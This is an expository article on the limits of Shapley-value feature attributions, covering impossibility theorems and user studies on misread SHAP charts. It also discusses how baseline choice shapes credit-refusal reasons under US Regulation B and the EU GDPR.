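Many people want an explanation so that they can get a different result next time. Kumar and colleagues show why a Shapley value is a poor guide for them, using a model with one feature:

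f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the average output is 0. A person at x = 1 gets an output of 2 and a score of +2. She may conclude that a higher x would help her further, but 2 is the highest output the model can give.

In the same model, a person with a fairly typical value, about x = −0.41, gets a score of zero. Moving to x = 1 would raise this person's output by 2, while the person with the large score can't improve.

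A better reference case doesn't solve this problem either. The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with a recent default or very high debts. If an applicant with both problems is compared with an accepted applicant who has neither, each problem gets half the blame, although fixing only one wouldn't change the decision. As Kumar and colleagues explain, a Shapley value averages many contributions, and the effect of changing one feature is just one of them.

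They conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, and advise against using them except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear meaning. Främling goes further, calling influence "inadequate for outcome explanation purposes even for simple models", with the linear model as his main example.

The two criticisms differ on that example. Kumar and colleagues think that Shapley values fit people's intuitions fairly well in additive models. Their objections mostly concern models with interactions. For example, if a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero, all the features get equal scores, even if one value is 100 times another. Främling objects to Shapley values even in linear models, because they give average values a score of zero.

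His objection depends on what an outcome explanation is for. A score of zero for the feature with the largest weight is clearly inadequate if the explanation is meant to show how much each feature could change the outcome, but it is adequate if the explanation is meant to account for a difference from the average. His decision-theory definition of importance is a reasonable starting point for advice to an applicant, but it is also legitimate to ask why an outcome differs from the average.

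### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) turned this kind of criticism into a general proof. The proof applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

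The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved within some neighbourhood of its present value. The user might want to decide, for example, whether the output would stay flat or rise. Let p be the user's chance of answering correctly when the output stays flat, and q the chance when it rises, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Then

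p + q ≤ 1

A user can reach this limit by tossing a coin (p = q = 0.5) or by always answering "flat" (p = 1, q = 0). In the worst case, using the scores is therefore no better than guessing.

Typical values are the simplest example. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider three models whose outputs are x, 1 − x and a constant 0.5. At x = 0.5, all three output 0.5, which is also each model's average output, so x scores zero in each. But raising x would raise the first output, lower the second and leave the third unchanged.

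The proof extends this to any feature value and any score. A model's curve can have any shape near the instance, and it can be bent elsewhere to shift the average output until the score is the required one.

This argument requires that the feature can vary around its present value, that some background data lie outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues show that neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, since they can represent any function made of straight segments.

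A linear model isn't flexible enough, and the paper treats it as an exception where the scores do reveal the model's behaviour. But this exception doesn't cover typical values. A user can normally recover a feature's weight by dividing its score by the difference between its value and its average. If the value equals the average, both the score and the difference are zero, so the user can't recover the weight this way.

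The theorem also doesn't establish how often the scores fail on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and moved individual features by up to a tenth of their range in either direction. They then tested whether the features with large scores were the ones the output was most sensitive to. This amounts to a direct test of whether a small score indicates that the output hardly depends on the feature. They also tested whether the sign of a score showed which way to move the feature.

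SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and the model's slope did much better on some tabular data. Integrated gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum, as one would expect if typical values were part of the problem.

The test of direction put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage by treating a positive score as a prediction that a higher value would raise the output. This rule fails for every below-average value even in a linear model, because the score and the weight then have opposite signs. A reader who knew the average could correct for that. The result is therefore good evidence against a common way of reading the scores, but weaker evidence that they contain no useful information about direction.

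Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough changed inputs to find out, an approach CI also follows. By their formula, about five runs would be enough to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability, if one feature varies by up to 5% and the output never changes faster than the feature. For ten features varied together, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs.

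A later theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) deals with a separate problem, the ranking of strongly correlated features.

### From a zero score to an ignored feature

Merrick and Taly prove that if changing a feature never changes the model's output, for any input, then the feature scores zero whatever the reference cases are. Their proof doesn't show the converse, that the model ignores any feature that scores zero. Much of the confusion comes from assuming the converse is true.

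| Inference | Valid? |
|---|---|
| The model ignores the feature, so its score is zero | Yes |
| The score isn't zero, so the model uses the feature | Yes |
| The score is zero, so the model ignores the feature | No |
| The model uses the feature, so its score isn't zero | No |

The two valid inferences hold for exact scores calculated without the matching rule, which can give an ignored feature a nonzero score.

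Researchers have drawn the invalid conclusion in print. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which reported that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That claim may still be true, and someone could test it by removing each criterion and recalculating the measure.

Scores from many instances are much better evidence of whether the model ignores a feature than a single score is. In the diabetes model, body mass index scores zero for a patient with the average value, but it will probably get a nonzero score for the next patient, while the seven ignored features will score zero again. If the features are independent, the model ignores any feature that scores exactly zero for every possible instance. Developers can compare scores across many instances because they have the data, but an applicant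 sees only her own scores.

### The method and its label

A typical value's near-zero score follows from the definition of Shapley values and correctly describes the difference from the average. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude from their examples of cancellation that Shapley values for explainability are "fundamentally flawed", but that judgement is too harsh for typical values. A chart titled "What sets this applicant apart from the average applicant" could leave out a typical income without making a false claim. Software developers are at fault when they call the same chart "feature importance" and omit the reference cases, and so is anyone who uses it to decide what to change.

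But a better title wouldn't fix everything. The score of 3 for the hour of the day was a correct average, but it hid large differences in both directions that even a reader who understood it perfectly couldn't have recovered. The method discards that information when it averages the comparisons, although reporting their spread would need no extra Shapley calculations. Even with carefully chosen reference cases, the method is also unsuited to finding out what would change a prediction, because that requires the outputs for changed inputs, which the scores don't contain.

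## Do users conclude that a feature with a near-zero score does not matter?

The algebra shows that a feature with a near-zero score can still matter, but only a study of users can show whether they assume it doesn't. An applicant who sees an empty bar next to her income might assume that the lender ignores income, or she might know that lenders care about income and conclude that hers is typical.

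### What a direct test would involve

The simplest test would be to show people an influence chart for an instance with some typical values, then ask what would happen to the prediction if a feature with a score near zero changed. Suppose a model ignores feature A and gives equal weight to features B and C, and the person the chart describes has an average value for B and a high value for C.

| Feature | Score on the chart | Effect of raising the feature |
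|---|---|---|
| A (ignored by the model) | 0 | none |
| B (average value) | 0 | output rises |
| C (high value) | +20 | output rises |

Readers can't tell A from B using the chart. Participants would choose between "rise", "fall", "stay the same" and "can't tell from this chart", and the last answer would be correct for all three features. The main result would be the share of people who answer "stay the same" for B.

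The features would need neutral names, because people who see the word "income" can answer from general knowledge. Half the participants could see the chart titled "feature importance" and the other half could see it titled "difference from the average applicant", to show how much of any misreading comes from the title. A further question, such as which feature the applicant should try to change first, would show whether the misreading affects decisions. The chart should also mix large scores with small ones, since explanations in which every score is near zero are rare.

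Främling still listed user studies as future work in 2024. Other researchers have tested whether people make related mistakes, and their results are indirect evidence about this one.

### Do people read a score as the effect of a change?

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, asked a question very close to the one needed to test this directly. They ran two online experiments, with 267 and 279 participants who had at least a bachelor's degree. A model predicted the price of a house in Boston from 12 features, and participants saw the SHAP scores for that prediction.

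Each participant worked with two of three kinds of chart: a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. The waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and adds the scores one by one until it reaches the prediction for the house. The force plot lines up the positive and negative scores on either side of the prediction. Participants answered nine questions for each chart.

In one question, participants had to say whether the predicted price would rise, fall or stay the same if "feature X" increased, or whether you cannot tell. The right answer was "you cannot tell", because SHAP scores alone don't contain this information, but 91% of participants expected a rise or a fall.

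This result has two plausible explanations, with opposite implications for near-zero scores. Participants may have read the score as the effect of raising the feature. If so, they should take a zero to mean that a change would do nothing, which is the mistake Främling worries about. But Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense, such as the assumption that more crime must lower house prices. Someone who reasons like that would give the same answer whatever the chart showed, so a score of zero for crime wouldn't convince them that crime is irrelevant.

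The published question doesn't name feature X or give its score, so the 91% is hard to interpret. At most 9% of participants can have answered "stay the same". If X had a score near zero, that low share would be evidence against Främling's worry. If X had a large score, the result shows only that people draw conclusions about change that the chart can't support.

The other questions show which parts of a SHAP chart people find easy. The regression for the first experiment gives these estimated chances of a correct answer for a typical participant with a bar chart.

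| Subject of the question | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Which features contribute most or least | 87% |
| Whether features raise or lower the price | 44% |
| What several scores add up to | 49% |

The 44% understates how well people read the signs, because it includes the question about feature X, which nearly everyone got wrong. Even so, participants were much better at comparing bar lengths than at anything else. Comparing lengths is misleading when a feature has a typical value, because the length of its bar doesn't reflect how much changing that value could matter.

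The wording of the easy questions may have rewarded this misreading. In one question template, participants had to identify which feature was among the three "most" or "least" important contributors to the predicted price. A feature with a near-zero score contributes little to the difference in predicted price between this house and the average one. But a participant who believed that the model hardly used the feature would have given the same correct answer.

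The experiments also provide a little evidence about baselines. A waterfall plot shows the average prediction as its starting point, while a plain bar chart doesn't need to show it. Participants did about equally well with both. But they weren't asked what the starting point meant in any of the nine questions, so the experiments can't show whether seeing it changes how people interpret a small score.

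In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) also found that people were willing to answer questions that a chart didn't give them enough information to answer. They tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from seven biomarkers. One was a bar chart of each biomarker's overall importance to the model.

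For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could check one against the chart, such as that glucose was the most important biomarker. The other was impossible to infer, such as that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, because the chart contained no information about direction.

With the importance chart, 68% of participants judged the first kind of statement correctly. Fewer than 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the second kind, and the study's regression coefficients suggest about 20%. Random guessing among three options would have produced 33%. Participants who got this question wrong were also more confident than those who got it right.

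General knowledge could again explain some of the errors, since many people know that a high BMI is linked to diabetes. Unlike SHAP scores for one person, the bars had no baseline and described the whole model. One of the two models was a decision tree that used only three of the seven biomarkers, so the other four had an importance of zero. Anyone who concluded that those four didn't matter to the model would have been right.

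The study is therefore evidence that people over-read explanations in general, but it doesn't test typical values. It does suggest one way the mistake could arise. Xuan and colleagues used a bar chart because SHAP and LIME commonly use one. Someone who has correctly learned that an empty bar means "unimportant" on a chart of the whole model could easily apply the same rule to a similar chart of one person's scores.

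### What happens when a chart leaves out small scores?

Explanation tools often show only the largest scores, so people may never see a bar near zero. Two studies used displays of this kind.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), participants acted as private lenders on a loan platform. A moderator supervised 40 of them by video call, and another 107 took part online on their own. Most had no practical knowledge of AI. A model used seven categorical features to predict each borrower's chance of missing a payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with red shading on values that raised the predicted risk above the 32% average and blue shading on values that lowered it.

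The researchers left out effects smaller than one percentage point because they considered them negligible. This rule can hide the score of a common value even when the feature has a large effect. Suppose 95% of borrowers share one value of a yes/no feature, and switching to the other value would raise the predicted risk by 15 points. The common value scores −0.75 points, so its cell stays blank, while the rare value scores +14.25 and gets strong shading.

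Participants had better ways to discover this than an applicant with a single chart would. They could compare borrowers, load a new set of 16, and change the values in a made-up request to see what the model predicted. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and took a test on predicting its output. At each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Stage | Moderated group | Online group |
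|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight test questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Chromik and colleagues interpret the falling ratings as an illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it or use what they know.

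This is evidence about comprehension in general, and the reported results don't separate questions about features with blank cells from the rest. The test was hard, since most questions required participants to place the model's output within a band of 20 percentage points. No group received a different kind of explanation, so the study can't show that Shapley values create a stronger illusion than other methods would.

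Six of the moderated participants thought aloud as they worked. Some of them built rules from a few features, for instance that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also had an effect. The paper doesn't report whether the overlooked features had small scores in the cases these participants had seen. If they did, this would be an example of users mistaking a small score for a sign that a feature doesn't matter.

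The second study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), compared different baselines directly. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets, on subjects such as credit, card fraud and maternal health. Reviewers saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation based on one of eight versions of the Shapley value, and decided whether the case was risky. They also rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

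The table gives odds ratios for four of the eight versions. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| How the method fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
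| Values from all background cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values from matching background cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. The baseline of averages and the matching rule both raised confidence. Reviewers found the baseline of zeros significantly more confusing than the average explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations could therefore encourage people to rely too much on a model without improving their decisions.

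The result for the baseline of averages is the most relevant here because that baseline gives an average value a score of exactly zero. It made reviewers more confident without making them measurably more accurate. But changing the baseline changes every score on the chart, so the scores of typical values may not have caused this result. The accuracy estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.6, so the baseline could have moderately harmed or moderately improved accuracy.

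The study provides less evidence on how people read a small score, because its charts showed only the four features with the largest scores. The data sets had between 6 and 54 features, so each chart left out between 2 and 50 of them. Reviewers could look up the values of the omitted features in a separate panel, which graphed how common each value was but didn't show how the model would respond to a different one.

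A missing bar could mislead people more than an empty one, since it gives them no reason to think about the feature. Xuan and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Another of their explanations plotted how the prediction changed as two biomarkers varied. Fewer than 39% of participants recognised that this plot couldn't show whether those two were the most influential of the seven. If people assume a feature must be important because a chart includes it, they may also assume that the features it omits are unimportant. None of these three studies measured what participants thought about the features they couldn't see.

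### Is a case near the decision boundary a typical case?

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP explanations were significantly harder to understand for cases near the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Cases near the boundary can be far from average, so this result may not apply to average cases. Suppose a lender's applicants have an average predicted risk of 14%, and the lender refuses anyone above 8%. An applicant at 8% is on the boundary, but her SHAP scores must add up to −6 percentage points. An applicant at 14% could have a score of zero for every feature, and the lender would clearly refuse him.

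The study involved 46 people with technical backgrounds. Of these, 22 worked with SHAP and 24 with LIME. The model used five features to classify homes in Boston as low-, medium- or high-price. Each participant studied explanations for three low-price homes, then answered four questions about each of two others. The model's confidence that the home was low-price was high for one of these two and lower for the other. The questions were about which two features most influenced the low-price class and how particular values affected its probability.

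Jalali and colleagues made sure that several features contributed to the classification of each of the three homes they explained, so participants learned from charts with several substantial scores rather than from null explanations. Participants also had to apply what they had learned to new homes. A Shapley value describes a single instance, so people could read all three charts correctly and still misjudge a new home where the model behaves differently.

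This may have some connection with small scores. When a model gives a lower probability that a home is low-price, that probability may be closer to the average, which leaves a smaller gap for the scores to divide. The study wasn't designed to isolate this effect, so its result is best treated as evidence about comprehension in general.

The study's preparations are more useful for designing a direct test. In an early trial, participants tended to rely on their own ideas about names such as "crime rate" instead of the information in the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. The trial makes it more plausible that participants used common sense to answer many of the questions about feature X in the experiments by Collaris and colleagues, which used real names. Knowing the subject well may therefore protect people from the misreading, which may be most likely when a feature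 has an unfamiliar or technical name.

### Do experts avoid the mistake?

At least some experts do. The cancer-trial study quoted by Bilodeau and colleagues treated Shapley values close to zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect. This is a clear example, but one example can't show how common the inference is.

Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to help much with reading the charts either. When Collaris and colleagues combined their two experiments, people who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The effect was small and participants rated their own knowledge, so this doesn't show that expertise makes people worse at reading the charts, but it does suggest that a short course in machine learning wouldn't prevent misreadings.

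Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). According to Chromik and colleagues, data scientists and machine-learning engineers in that work took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in their data or models. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, cite it as evidence that even experienced developers misuse these tools and trust them too much. Neither summary mentions near-zero scores or baselines, so the finding supports only a general concern about over-trust.

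Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning developers in 2020, some of whom were recruited because they had written about SHAP or a similar package or contributed to its code. All ten used charts that rank features by the average size of their scores across many cases. This was a surprise, because the interviews weren't designed to explore the use of such charts. The developers used the rankings to check whether a model relied on sensible features, to tell colleagues what it had learned, and to decide which features to examine more closely.

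As the earlier yes/no examples showed, these rankings understate a feature when nearly everyone shares the same value. Some of the developers pointed out that the average understates rare features that have a large influence when present. One called ranking a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", but still thought it could show whether a model relied on reasonable features.

So at least some experienced users don't believe that a low average score proves a feature is unimportant. But they could still overlook important features because of how they use the rankings. A developer who examines only the top-ranked features will miss a rare but powerful one at the bottom of the list, whatever she thinks its score means.

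In a second study, seven of the ten looked at the usual ranking for a model and answered questions about how the model behaved. They then saw rankings based on four different summary statistics and reconsidered their answers. The extra rankings made them more aware of the model's complications, and so less certain that they understood it. This suggests that the usual ranking had made the model look simpler than it was, although seven people are too few to show how common the effect is.

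Specialists can lose track of the baseline too. Okeson and colleagues, who include Scott Lundberg, a creator of SHAP, write that a case's scores add up to its expected prediction. Collaris and colleagues write that a reader can work out the final prediction from the scores alone, although they describe the baseline correctly elsewhere. Both statements leave out the average prediction, which must be added to the scores to get the prediction for a case. These are probably slips of wording, but they show how easily people who know the method well can describe a score as if it had no reference point.

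## What happens when a credit refusal is explained against the average?

In the United States, a lender that refuses consumer credit must give the "principal reasons" for doing so. The official guidance describes two ways to choose those reasons, and both compare the applicant with an average. The explanation can therefore omit a factor on which the applicant is typical, even if a better result on that factor alone would have reversed the decision.

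### The duty to give reasons

Congress created the duty to explain credit refusals in 1976, when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. One purpose was to prevent discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that notices can serve this purpose only if they faithfully state the reasons for the decision. Otherwise, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason instead.

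Lenders must give specific reasons, so telling an applicant that she missed the qualifying score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on this part of the regulation, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors (features, in the terms used so far) that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) applies the rule to a bank that doubted whether a mortgage applicant's income would continue. The bank shouldn't give "insufficient income" as its reason, because the applicant's current income was sufficient.

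A lender may still write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and the Bureau thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. An applicant may therefore see only a few factor names, with no scores or chart. If her score for a factor is near zero, the notice won't list that factor.

These requirements remained in place after a major revision of Regulation B in 2026. The Bureau's new rule, in force since 21 July, removed liability for practices that have a discriminatory effect without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the rule, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notices among the parts left unchanged. The lawsuit described in *Trump Administration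 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) concerns three protections other than the notices.

The Bureau withdrew a 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circular had confirmed that lenders who refuse credit using complex algorithms must still give applicants accurate reasons. The commentary itself contains no exception for complex models.

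### The two averages in Regulation B

The commentary's two methods are designed for scoring systems that add up points for each factor. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The near-pass method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, while the all-applicant method uses the average for everyone who applied. Lenders may instead use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

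In a points system, an applicant's shortfall on a factor is the average points for that factor minus the applicant's own points. This is the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed, so an applicant with average points has a shortfall of zero. One method uses near-passing applicants as the background data for the average, and the other uses all applicants.

Suppose the pass mark is 110 and an applicant scores 90. The averages below are for near-passing applicants and add up to 115.

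| Factor | Her points | Average | Maximum | Shortfall from average | Shortfall from maximum | Her total if this factor alone reached its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 130 |
| B | 15 | 30 | 40 | 15 | 25 | 115 |
| C | 15 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 105 |

The near-pass method lists B and then C. Measuring from the maximum instead puts A first, followed by B and C. The applicant needed 20 more points, which she could have gained from A alone or from B alone. Full marks on C alone would have left her on 105, still a refusal. The near-pass method therefore omits A, which could have changed the outcome by itself, and includes C, which could have done so only in combination with another factor.

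The list of B and C still accurately describes how she differs from a typical applicant who just passes. That applicant has 25 more points than she does, 15 from B and 10 from C. If she had matched the average on both factors, she would have passed with 115. Matching it only on B would have left her with 105, and only on C with 100.

Leaving out A doesn't appear to break the rule against omitting a principal reason. The commentary doesn't define a principal reason as a factor that could have reversed the decision, and a creditor using either of its methods wouldn't choose A, which has no shortfall, ahead of B and C.

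The two official methods can also give different results. Suppose all applicants, including those far below the pass mark, average 45 points on A, 20 on B and 22 on C. She is then 15 points above average on A, 5 below on B and 7 below on C. The all-applicant method would rank C first, although C is the only factor that couldn't have reversed the refusal on its own.

### The case for the average

The shortfall from the maximum is the "possible rise" in Främling's potential influence plot, expressed in points, and it has the same limitation, since the applicant may be unable to achieve that rise. Suppose A is the length of her credit history, with full marks at 25 years, and B is the share of her credit limits that she is using. She might be able to pay down her cards within months, but she can't make her credit history 15 years longer. In that case, the near-pass method gives her the more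 useful first reason.

A maximum baseline also tends to give many applicants the same main reason. If this applicant had scored 70 on A, her shortfall from the maximum would be 30, more than her shortfall of 25 on B. The notice would then name A as the main reason, even though her score on A was ten points above the average for people who just passed. The contrastive defence of influence scores is most persuasive here, because it is sensible for her to want to know how she differs from people who got the loan.

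However, explanations using either baseline can include reasons an applicant can't act on, because neither baseline accounts for how hard a change would be. If C were the length of her credit history, the near-pass method would name it too.

Lenders may also have automatic rules, and a refusal under one of these can't be explained by comparing the applicant with the average. If a lender automatically refuses someone because of a bankruptcy, for example, the commentary says it must disclose the bankruptcy and can't substitute the factors with the largest shortfalls.

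### Reason codes from Shapley values

A machine-learning model with interactions has no fixed number of points for each feature, so lenders need another way to divide the shortfall. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values with a single baseline in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their method compares the refused applicant with a reference point that the model would accept, then divides the difference in estimated risk among the features. The features with the largest shares are given as the reasons for the refusal.

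Risk here is in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of default. As with any single baseline, a feature scores zero when the applicant's value equals the baseline value.

The reasons given for the refusal then depend on the reference value chosen for each feature. Nair and colleagues say it is common to use the feature's maximum or something close to it, but suggest that a percentile such as the median would arguably be more reasonable. If using the maximum gives different reasons from using the official averages, as it did in the points example, a lender can't safely rely on the commentary's acceptance of methods with "substantially similar" results.

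Nair and colleagues consider the nearest accepted point the most favourable reference for the applicant, because it shows the smallest changes that would have led to acceptance. A lender could also search for that point by varying only the features the applicant can change. But the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal is an estimate, and a separate reference for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. Nair and colleagues don't recommend any one reference.

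They demonstrated the method on a neural network trained on simulated credit card applications. The model refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 25%. They used the 75th percentile of each feature as the reference, which gave a risk of 1.6%. They then grouped correlated features and calculated each group's share of the gap from the reference for two refused applicants.

| Group | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
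|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Accounts and amounts past due | 0% | 75.7% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Use of available credit | 0.5% | −0.3% |

Overdue accounts score zero for the first applicant because both she and the reference have none. The model does use this information, since overdue accounts explain most of the second applicant's gap. The zero is unlikely to mislead the first applicant about what to improve, because she already has the best value. The zero for A was a problem in the points example because the average was well below the maximum.

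The distance to the reference matters more in her case. Her log-odds were −0.88 and the 25% cutoff is −1.10, so she missed acceptance by 0.22. The reference was at −4.12, so the explanation divides up a gap of 3.24, nearly 15 times the improvement she needed. Her three credit inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and Nair and colleagues describe their effect as mostly linear. At roughly 0.34 per inquiry, one fewer would probably have been enough for acceptance. She couldn't learn that from a notice that listed "length of credit history" and "credit inquiries".

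### Changing the comparison applicants

A reference close to the pass mark avoids explaining such a large gap, but the lender still has to make a choice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compares refused applicants with people who had only just passed, using simulated credit records and a model that refused the riskiest 20%. Sudjianto was also one of the Wells Fargo researchers.

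For each refused applicant, they chose two sets of 50 passing applicants close to the cutoff. One set was picked at random. The other contained those the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often its decision trees put them in the same final group.

One refused applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Late payments contributed most to the refusal when the applicant was compared with the broad sample. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27% of their available credit on average. The model and the applicant's record were the same in both comparisons.

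The explanation changes because typical values score near zero. Choosing people with similar late payments makes late payments more typical of the comparison group, so they explain less of the gap. Both explanations add up correctly, and Sudjianto and Burakov point out that Shapley's rule gives no reason to prefer either comparison group. The near-pass method in Regulation B averages over applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the commentary gives no guidance on selecting only those who resemble the person refused.

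The wording of the notice may still be unclear after the comparison group has been chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the share of credit used as one group of features, because changing one without the others could create an impossible record. A large combined score for these features doesn't show whether the lender should name a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

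These examples show that the baseline can change the reasons an applicant receives. They use simulated records, so they aren't evidence that real applicants have lost loans or taken the wrong steps because of the choice of baseline.

### The European right to an explanation

EU law instead entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

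An operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The information even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

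The equal weighting was a statement about importance, which influence scores leave out. CK's case shows that importance alone can also be inadequate. She was told nothing about what Främling calls utility, so she couldn't tell from the equal weights which of her own values counted against her.

A later Austrian court appointed an expert, who proposed that she receive the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company can't just send a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

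The judgment also bears on the choice of baseline. Under it, a national court could find an explanation of this kind of profiling clear enough if it tells the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. In the points example, the lender could say that 20 more points on either A or B would have been enough, and that no result on C alone would have changed the decision. It would then have to convert the points into years, euros or whatever units the factors use.

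A list of shortfalls from the average doesn't contain this information. Shortfalls from the maximum contain only part of it, because they show how far each factor could rise but not where the decision changes. The lender has to find that point by running the model on altered data. However, the remark describes one way to satisfy the right to an explanation, and doesn't prohibit comparisons with an average or require a particular explanation method.

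The European right is also meant to help people check that their data are correct and contest the decision, as well as learn how to succeed next time. Suppose the applicant in the points example should have received 85 points on A, but an error in her file reduced them to 60. Correcting it would raise her total from 90 to 115 and reverse the refusal. An explanation that named only B and C would give her no reason to look at A, although Article 15 also entitles her to see her data.

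## Which changes to an explanation reduce the problem?

Developers can use a different baseline, state what would change the outcome, score related features together, or redraw the chart. A different baseline or joint scores can make an explanation more relevant to the reader, but some features with large effects will still score near zero. The explanation has to include the model's output for other values of these features to reveal their effects.

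### Choosing another baseline

Suppose a feature between 0 and 1 adds 0.4x to the output. With a single baseline b, its score is 0.4(x − b).

| Value of x | Baseline 0 | Baseline 0.5 | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |

Moving the baseline away from 0.5 removes the zero score for a person at 0.5, but a person at the new baseline then scores zero. Averaging over background data doesn't solve this either. In an additive model, if a feature's effect is continuous, it must equal its average at some value of the feature, and that value scores zero.

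If a high output is good, a baseline of 1 makes a score of zero easier to interpret, because only people with the best value get that score. But as with credit refusals, other people may have no way of reaching that value.

An explanation can also compare a person with similar people who got the opposite outcome. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use the 100 accepted applicants closest to a refused one as the background data. They measure closeness in percentile ranks, so that gaps in income and age are comparable. They also add an arrow to each feature, pointing up if the accepted neighbours' average value is higher than the applicant's and down if it is lower.

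The new background can change the sign of a score. In one of their illustrations, a feature appears to count against refusal when the background is the whole training set, but contributes most to the refusal when the background is accepted neighbours.

Albini and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. Each user sees between one and five top features, changes those that count against her in the direction of the arrows, and stops when the decision reverses. Her total change is the number of percentiles she has moved across all features. The table compares the method with a version of SHAP that uses all cases with the opposite prediction as the background. Each number is the percentage of cases in which the new method reversed the decision with a smaller total change than SHAP, minus the percentage in which it required a larger one.

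| Features the user can change | Home equity credit | Lending Club loans | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
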